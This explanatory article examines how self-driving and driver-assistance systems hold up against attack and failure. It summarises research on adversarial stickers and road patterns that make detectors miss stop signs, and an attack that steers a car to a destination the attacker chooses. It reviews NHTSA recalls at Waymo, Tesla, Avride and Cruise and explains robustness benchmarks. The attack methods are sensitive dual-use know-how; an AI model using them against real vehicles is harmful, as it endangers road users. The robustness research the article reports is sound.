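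The researchers printed full-size stop signs with the stickers on them and filmed the signs beside a real road from distances of 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance bands, they measured the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign. A driving simulator then deleted the same share of stop-sign detections at each distance. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and conventional controllers. The attacker had every advantage, including full knowledge of the detector.

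The attacks' average success rate across the distance bands ranged from 5% to 71%, depending on the pairing. The car still stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

Tracking compensated for the detector's errors. With Apollo's settings, a tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. The tracker therefore only has to be following the sign when the car reaches the last point where it can still brake in time, which was about 15 metres from the sign at 30 miles per hour. One of the stickers hid the sign from the YOLO v3 detector about half the time overall, but mostly at long range. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, which was plenty for the tracker to follow it.

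The 71% also overstates the sticker's effect. It comes from an older detection model, YOLO v2, which could not detect even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. The average counts misses at those distances as successes for the attack. By the same calculation, the model missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the sticker added only about five percentage points.

However, the simulation probably made the car look more robust than it is, because it deleted detections at random, frame by frame. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of six misses in a row is only about 5%. Real misses tend to come in streaks, and a long streak makes a tracker drop the object.

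The car also braked hard. Its stopping distances imply a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 35 miles per hour in about 20 metres. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres, and at that distance one of the original stickers hid the sign completely. When Wang and colleagues simulated the gentler braking, this sticker made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with one tracker setting and 50% with another. So the finding of no violations holds for a car that brakes sharply enough to stop even when it detects the sign late.

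### An attack designed around the whole car

The earlier attackers had treated all distances alike. Wang and colleagues argued that this wasted much of the attackers' effort, because fooling the detector affects whether the car stops only at intermediate distances. At very long range the detector can't detect the sign anyway, and once the car is too close to stop, detecting it makes no difference.

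They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used to design the stickers. A sign's apparent size doubles each time the distance to it halves, so a car approaching at a steady speed records many frames in which the sign looks small and few in which it looks large. Earlier designs weighted all sizes equally.

With both changes, the same attack methods became far more effective against the car. The table shows the redesigned stickers' results at the speeds the team reported. The original stickers caused no violations in any of these cases.

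| Detector | Sign missed, original sticker | Sign missed, redesigned sticker | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, although the detectors' overall miss rates rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. (The 10% at 25 miles per hour required a further adjustment to the sticker.) Correcting only the sizes produced a violation rate of 20%, and correcting only the range produced 28%. The detector's average error rate is a poor guide to what the car will do. One sticker with a 71% success rate caused no violations, while another with a 62% success rate caused a violation every time at 35 miles per hour.

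In the same simulator, attacks succeeded more often on pedestrians than on stop signs. A patterned T-shirt from an earlier study, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, led the car to hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. Tracking therefore doesn't reliably protect a car, even against attacks designed without tracking in mind. The simulated car relied on a camera, though, and a car with lidar would have another chance to detect a person. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of cross-check to make attacks harder, but not as a complete defence.

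### Four production cars

A commercial car may behave quite differently from research software, and an attacker doesn't normally know the parameters of the AI model it runs. In tests presented in February 2025, Wang and colleagues used four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team does not say which four it tested or which result belongs to which car.

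They chose the three published sticker attacks that had worked on detectors they weren't designed against. They used each attack to design stickers against each of two publicly available detectors, then put the stickers in front of the cars to see if they would fool them too. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions make 30 combinations.

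Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. No map could have contained these temporary signs, so a car that displayed one had read it with its sensors. The cars read every unaltered sign correctly.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed on every pass, and the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, succeeded on every pass. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for unfamiliar detectors. The reported transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The two successful methods had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The third method had a reported rate of 89.8% and had earlier succeeded against an unidentified commercial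 car, but it did not fool any of the four cars.

The average includes cars that resisted the attack, so it understates the danger to the vulnerable one. Two different stickers, designed without any knowledge of that car's software, removed the stop sign from its display every time. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned the sign reader to avoid false alarms, or that a long development cycle had left the car with an older model, but they could not check either explanation.

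Three passes are too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that works 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues also say their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That claim is too broad, because the figure counts every car sold that year by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

### Sign memory

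Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and found a design that makes hiding a sign much harder. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's type and location until they had passed the spot.

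Memory has opposite effects on the two main aims an attacker can have. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to fool the detector at every moment when it might otherwise recognise and store the sign. To invent a sign, fooling it once is enough. Suppose there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds with probability $p_j$ at moment $j$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

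If a car can recognise a sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and takes a time $t$ to store the sign, the number of moments is $m = d/(vt)$. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which allows roughly 20 moments if storing a sign takes about a tenth of a second. An attack that hides the sign must succeed at every moment, so a 90% chance at each gives an overall chance of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. An attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives an overall chance of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

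The experiments show only that one second is enough to store a sign. Wang and colleagues therefore use 2 to 5 moments in their own illustration, which narrows the gap but leaves it large.

| Success at each moment | Hide, 5 moments | Invent, 5 moments | Hide, 20 moments | Invent, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% | about 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | about 0% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 12% | over 99.9% |
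| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The formulas change the ranking of published attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three hiding attacks succeeded in 47% to 87% of frames on average, but their estimated success against a car with sign memory was only 5% to 45%. In many cases, the estimate was low because the attack was weak in a single distance band. One sticker hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. One earlier study included both a hiding attack and an inventing attack. Hiding seemed about three times as effective as inventing when counted by frames, but with memory taken into account, inventing succeeded 88% of the time and hiding 45%.

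By the same reasoning, a defence against hidden signs has to work only once as the car approaches, while a defence against invented signs has to work every time. If the attacker wants to change one sign into another, the result depends on whether the car uses its first reading or its latest.

The weak point of this arithmetic, as in the simulation, is the assumption that outcomes are independent. If the outcomes at all 20 moments were perfectly correlated, a 90% chance at each would mean a 90% chance overall. Outcomes on the production cars appear strongly correlated, because every combination either failed on all three passes or succeeded on all three. The products in the table are better read as one extreme of a range than as forecasts.

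Memory also explains less of the result than one might expect. The table sets each car's memory beside the number of attacks that worked.

| Car | Sign | Remembered the sign for a minute | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

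The one car without long-lasting memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a stop-sign reader with such memory. Poor transfer to an unfamiliar detector must explain much of the attacks' failure. The low speed may have contributed too, since a car at 5 miles per hour gets six times as many chances to recognise a sign as one at 30. The same stickers might therefore work better in ordinary traffic.

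The team tested only attacks that hide real signs from the production cars. It did not try to make the cars display signs that weren't there, though that would have been easier according to its own analysis.

### Systems that steer from camera images

An attacker facing an end-to-end system tries to change the car's path or steering. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source research systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The systems come from a public competition, and the team left their code unchanged. The team designed a pattern with full knowledge of each system's network, accounted for how it would look from each of the car's cameras, and placed it on a simulated road as if it were printed there.

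Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three systems, but they were sensitive to lighting. A pattern designed without correcting for the simulator's lighting failed against TCP, and so did random noise. Even for the successful attacks, Wong and colleagues had to switch off realistic lighting on the pattern itself, which no attacker could do outdoors.

Patterns designed to change the car's direction failed against TCP and NEAT. On a straight road, the pattern made TCP's network predict a path to the left, but the car stayed in its lane. Both systems have a simple rule that steers the car towards the next GPS point on the route if the network's path differs too much from it. When the team switched this rule off in TCP, the same patterns forced the car out of its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly even without the rule, probably because the controller that converts its path into steering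 smoothed out the error.

These results support placing a separate check after the learned planner, as Waymo does. A few lines of conventional code stopped an attack that had already succeeded against the network. However, the rule does nothing about a car that stops when it shouldn't. Wong and colleagues calculate that it makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town, but such attacks may still be possible in the rest.

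An attacker who can respond to the car does better than one who leaves a fixed pattern on the road. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put the pattern on a screen on the back of a car driving in front of the victim car. A camera beside the screen films the victim car, and software changes the pattern if that car isn't turning enough. They aim to lead the car to a different destination while it still obeys traffic rules, so that a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice.

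In the CARLA simulator, the attack diverted the victim car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues report high success against TCP and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that makes driving decisions from images and text. They also tried the method on a DonkeyCar, a small model car.

TCP appears in both studies, and the results seem to conflict. They may differ partly because a screen on a lead car stays in view for the whole journey, while a patch of road passes out of view in seconds. A gradual influence could keep the car's path within the limits of a rule that catches only large deviations. Sun and colleagues also designed their patterns to work despite variations in the car's other inputs, including its GPS targets. Whatever the explanation, resisting a fixed pattern at two places in a simulated town doesn't show that a system can resist an attacker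 who adapts.

The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must have a vehicle with a large screen, keep it directly in front of the victim, and have either the victim's model or one similar enough for the patterns to transfer. If the victim's car has a fixed route and a remote operations centre, its operator may also notice that it is going the wrong way.

### Driver assistance, research systems and robotaxis

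An outsider needs only a printed pattern to reliably make the driver-assistance systems in some production cars miss or misread a sign. How the car would respond is less certain, because the tests recorded what the systems read and displayed, not whether the cars braked. If the car only displays the sign, the driver can still see a stop sign and should stop. The risk is greater if the car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, or if the driver has come to depend on the system.

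Attacks can clearly make research systems drive wrongly. Attackers have made them run stop signs, hit pedestrians, stop on an open road and follow a route the attacker chose. Nearly all of these attacks took place in simulation, usually with full knowledge of the model, and the physical tests used cars small enough to carry. A simulator can leave out things that would change the outcome for a real car, such as a second sensor that would prevent the error or glare on a dirty lens that would make it worse.

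None of these studies attacked a robotaxi, and neither the 6.67% nor the 34 out of 39 should be applied to one, since a robotaxi such as Waymo's does not rely on cameras alone. Hiding a permanent stop sign that is on the car's map would probably accomplish little. A fake stop sign could work better, because the car has to obey temporary signs and so can't reject every sign it didn't expect. Lidar can confirm that a board is there, but not that it is genuine. The most likely result would be an unnecessary stop, which people can already cause with much simpler pranks.

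Outsiders also have fewer chances to search a robotaxi for weaknesses. Anyone can buy an ordinary car and try printed signs on it until one works, but robotaxis are not for sale, and an operator would probably notice a car that kept making errors at the same corner. Secrecy does not make the model robust, however. The companies have the parameters, sensor logs and complete software, so they could run white-box attacks on the whole vehicle themselves. Without published results from such tests, outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial car resists attack because its perception is robust, because other parts of the system compensate for its errors, or because nobody has yet tried the right pattern.

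## What has gone wrong on public roads?

Most failures of self-driving cars on public roads have not involved an attack. The cars have driven into floodwater, through closed freeway lanes and past school buses with children getting off, sometimes after correctly detecting what they should have stopped for.

The most detailed public evidence comes from filings with NHTSA, which can investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually updates the software or limits where and when the cars drive, rather than taking cars to a garage, and reports this to NHTSA. Companies write the recall reports themselves and often leave the cause field blank, so the reports are better evidence of what a car did than of why it did it.

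### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

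Waymo first responded on the day of the incident by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. When it filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended its San Antonio service and later resumed driving there, at first without customers.

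The restrictions soon proved insufficient. Later in May, videos showed two Waymos stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then suspended service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026), which relied partly on the New York Times. Waymo had earlier believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. The Atlanta cars may not have been on the faster roads that the recall covered, so the remedy may have been too narrow rather than ineffective. Either way, if cars can't be trusted to stop for floodwater, keeping them out of it depends on someone predicting where it will flood.

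The San Antonio car detected the water, but judging its depth is harder because a camera records only the surface. Most wet patches are harmless, and a car that stopped for all of them would block traffic whenever it rained. Waymo's filing doesn't establish whether the software underestimated the depth or judged the risk correctly and accepted too much of it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a second problem the same month. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars had not recognised the closures. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how the cars responded to closed roads.

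On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger in one of the cars, who said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Putting too much weight on other hazards would be a failure of judgement, since a car can detect every cone and still decide that driving between them is the safest way to avoid something else.

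Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same cones, whereas human drivers vary more. For the same reason, a crafted sign or sticker that fooled one robotaxi would probably fool the next.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the day after the Bay Area incidents, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a closed zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Waymo filed its amended report only three days later, which was too soon to show whether the fix had worked.

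### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus, is swung out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

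In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained in unusual detail why its cars sometimes drove on when they had been waiting for a school bus. Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to clear the path.

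The features had existed before without causing this behaviour. They failed when another part of the software began sending them different predictions, although the buses looked the same. Testing each part alone could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo sent the fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

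But cars continued to pass school buses. The Austin school district reported 19 cases, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's updates. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. The old software cannot explain a case on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025).

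At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. The car sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop, so it would have done better here without human help.

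On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when every affected car was supposed to have the remedy. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

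Neither fact shows whether the fix worked. Cars with the defect were on the road for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA had almost a year of reports from after it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's claim is also weaker than it looks, because a citation is issued only if someone records and pursues the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Still, if the fix had removed the behaviour, there would have been few incidents to count afterwards. The fix may have corrected the fault Waymo identified while other faults caused the same behaviour, as the remote worker's mistake did in January.

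### Sun, fog and dust

Tesla's case is the closest to natural corruption. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, it added software to detect when the camera images were too poor and alert the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in which Tesla's FSD software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

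No software can fully recover what a camera fails to record when it points into a low sun. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD kept driving in such conditions without alerting the driver. Doing so would resemble the confident mistakes of the attacked digit networks. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they needed to intervene.

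The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the number could be higher.

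Tesla started developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the degradation caused by glare. In July 2026 the agency asked for the tests behind this claim and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It is unclear from the request what the document says about the decision to drop radar.

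### Crashes with an operator aboard

Avride's robotaxis, which carry Uber passengers in Dallas, still have an operator behind the wheel, but they were in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The crashes led to an investigation in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes allegedly caused one minor injury.

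In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles over the lane changes. Avride said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software might "execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This describes the behaviour more than its cause. The car could have failed to detect a vehicle beside it, or detected the vehicle and wrongly predicted that it would make room.

Avride wrote that three software updates, all installed by late April, had already solved the problem by restricting lane changes and preventing them when the software identified a conflict. The company was adding a collision warning for operators, because the sudden movements had left them too little time to react. NHTSA is also investigating failures to slow down and collisions with stationary objects, which the recall does not cover.

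### A pedestrian under the car

The crash that did most to bring down Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road, but here it was dangerous because the software had misperceived the crash. It wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over in response. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout, but that the software neither classified nor tracked them as a person.

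Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. The change was never properly tested in driverless service, because California had already suspended the company's driverless permits and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise also admitted in 2024 to submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. Recall filings are useful, but the false report is a reason not to rely on a company's first account of a serious crash.

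### Cones, crowds and mass bookings

People have deliberately interfered with robotaxis since at least 2023, using methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. That summer, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of robotaxi services put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars. The cars stopped and usually stayed there until someone removed the cones. In 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo and demanded a passenger's phone number, and the car did not drive away.

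These methods exploit the car's caution. A car that ignored an object on its bonnet or pushed past a person in the road would be harder to block but much more dangerous. More accurate perception would help only a little, since there really is a person in front of the car.

Mass bookings don't involve the car's perception. In 2025 a San Francisco programmer, Riley Walz, organised about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. The cars arrived as they were supposed to and filled the street. A company can respond by limiting bookings in one place, without making a neural network more robust. Crowds also set Waymos on fire in San Francisco in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025, and better software would not have saved those cars.

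A robotaxi that stops safely when someone blocks it can still cause harm if it stops in the wrong place. Dallas Observer describes video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. That happened without anyone interfering with the car, but someone who wanted to obstruct an emergency response could try to cause the same result on purpose.

### How many were failures of a neural network?

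The public accounts allow only a rough classification. In the table, "perception" means the software failed to recognise something relevant, "judgement" means it chose the wrong action, and "operations" means people running the service made the mistake.

| Case | What went wrong | Likely kind of cause | Did the remedy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Antonio flood | Detected the water but drove on | Judgement, though the exact cause is not public | First limits proved insufficient |
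| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Did not recognise the closures | Perception | More cars entered closed lanes in May |
| Waymo, Bay Area lanes | Drove between cones | Judgement, perception or both | Not known |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | Moved off too early | Judgement | Under investigation |
| Waymo, school bus in January 2026 | Remote worker gave a wrong answer | Operations | Not known |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Missed the degradation or warned too late | Perception | Might have affected 3 of 9 crashes |
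| Avride, lane changes | Moved towards vehicles in the next lane | Unclear | Yes, according to Avride |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Did not recognise a person under the car | Perception, then judgement | Never properly tested |
| Cones and blockades | Car stopped as designed | Human interference | No software defect to fix |

Perception clearly played a part in three of the eight malfunctions (Phoenix, Tesla and Cruise) and may have contributed in the Bay Area. Even in these cases, the companies don't identify the faulty component, so we can only infer that a neural network was responsible. That inference is reasonable because modern driving systems use neural networks for most perception, but a missing map update or a badly chosen threshold could cause some of the same behaviour.

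But robustness is broader than perception. If it includes the whole system's response to unusual conditions, the flood and the Bay Area cones also count, which makes five of the eight cases. The other three occurred in ordinary circumstances. One involved school buses, which are a daily sight, another a remote worker's mistake, and the third lane changes by Avride's cars in normal city traffic. These counts can't be used to estimate a share of all incidents, because the cases range from a single crash to a long series of violations and all attracted unusual attention.

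An older Waymo recall fits the broader definition. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it. The cars had detected the pickup, but Waymo said their software predicted its movement wrongly because it was at an odd angle to the tow truck. The company recalled the software in February 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) puts the number of vehicles at 444.

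Other cases are impossible to classify. Waymo gave no cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. When a Waymo appeared to run a red light in Dallas in May 2026, the company said the light "was heavily dimmed". That would suggest degraded input, but it is only the company's own explanation. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough around a school at drop-off time, which might be a question of judgement even if the car's perception worked perfectly.

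None of the malfunctions required an attacker, and people who interfered deliberately needed little more than a cone or a group with phones. The filings contain no confirmed attack with a crafted adversarial example, but they would be a poor way to find one. A sticker that made a car miss a sign might not cause a crash or lead to a report. If the car did crash, the first evidence would look like any other missed sign. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need the camera images, a reason to suspect the sticker and access to the model to test it.

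## How is robustness measured, and what do the scores say about driving?

Recall filings seldom identify the component that failed, because nobody controlled what the car's sensors recorded. Researchers have that control with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. They can change one thing, such as the thickness of fog, and measure how much worse a model does.

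Robustness benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the driving system they test. The simplest benchmarks test a network that names the object in a photograph. Others test detectors that locate objects around a car, or compare a predicted path with a human driver's. The most complete let the software drive in a simulator. Scores on several of these tests have improved a great deal, but most of the tests leave out the kinds of decisions that led to the Waymo recalls.

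### Photographs with fog and noise added

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how well image classifiers handle natural corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Developers are not supposed to train on them, because the test is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions outside its training data.

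Some corruptions hide the object more than others, so raw error rates are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean of the 15 values is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

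Here is an example with invented error rates for fog. The clean error rates are close to the real ones for AlexNet and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015.

| Network | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 300 |
| Newer network | 24% | 30% | 34% | 38% | 44% | 52% | 198 |

The newer network's corruption error for fog is 198/300, or 66%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. But it also makes far fewer mistakes on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second measure, the relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

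$$\frac{198 - 5 \times 24}{300 - 5 \times 44} = \frac{78}{80} \approx 98\%$$

By this measure, fog reduces the newer network's accuracy almost as much as it reduces AlexNet's. Nearly all of the newer network's apparent gain in robustness came from better accuracy on ordinary images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but the relative measure had barely changed since AlexNet and may have worsened slightly.

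Scores have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C for a model with nearly seven billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. These appear to be mean corruption errors, in which case the score has fallen by about three quarters since ResNet-50. The error rate on clean images fell by only about half, from 23.9% to 11.6%, so this time some of the gain is probably robustness. However, very large training sets are likely to contain many foggy, blurred and compressed photographs, so the test's corruptions differ less from a recent model's training data than they did from ResNet-50's.

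The lowest possible score is above zero. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object. A network that still classifies a hidden object correctly may be relying on the background.

### Photographs under attack

The usual benchmark for robustness to deliberate changes is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up because researchers kept overestimating their own defences. Its standard test, AutoAttack, creates new altered images for each network instead of using a fixed set. Three of its four attacks follow the network's gradients, while the fourth tries changes to square blocks of the image and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

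Every attack has to stay within a limit on how much it changes the picture. The main CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. The ImageNet limit is four steps. RobustBench also has a test that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5. This limit allows bigger changes to a handful of values but much smaller ones when the change is spread evenly, since moving all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74.

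The RobustBench leaderboard quickly exposed defences that didn't work. In a version from late 2020, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. On attacked images, four published defences scored less than 2%, and the best network scored 65.87%.

The best score had risen to 75.28% by July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 leaderboard networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each test. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

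| Test | Limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary network on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard has no networks from after 2024, so it shows how far one line of research had progressed by then. It also omits the large network that Zaremba and colleagues cited in 2025, which reached 71% on ImageNet under the same limit, nine points above the leaderboard's best.

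Bunzel argues that papers on defences obscure how much accuracy is lost in making networks robust, because they compare new robust networks with old robust ones rather than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 17.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network. The gap shrinks to 8.5 points when the ordinary network has the same design, which is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracy from published figures and did not retest the networks.

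### Damaged sensor data

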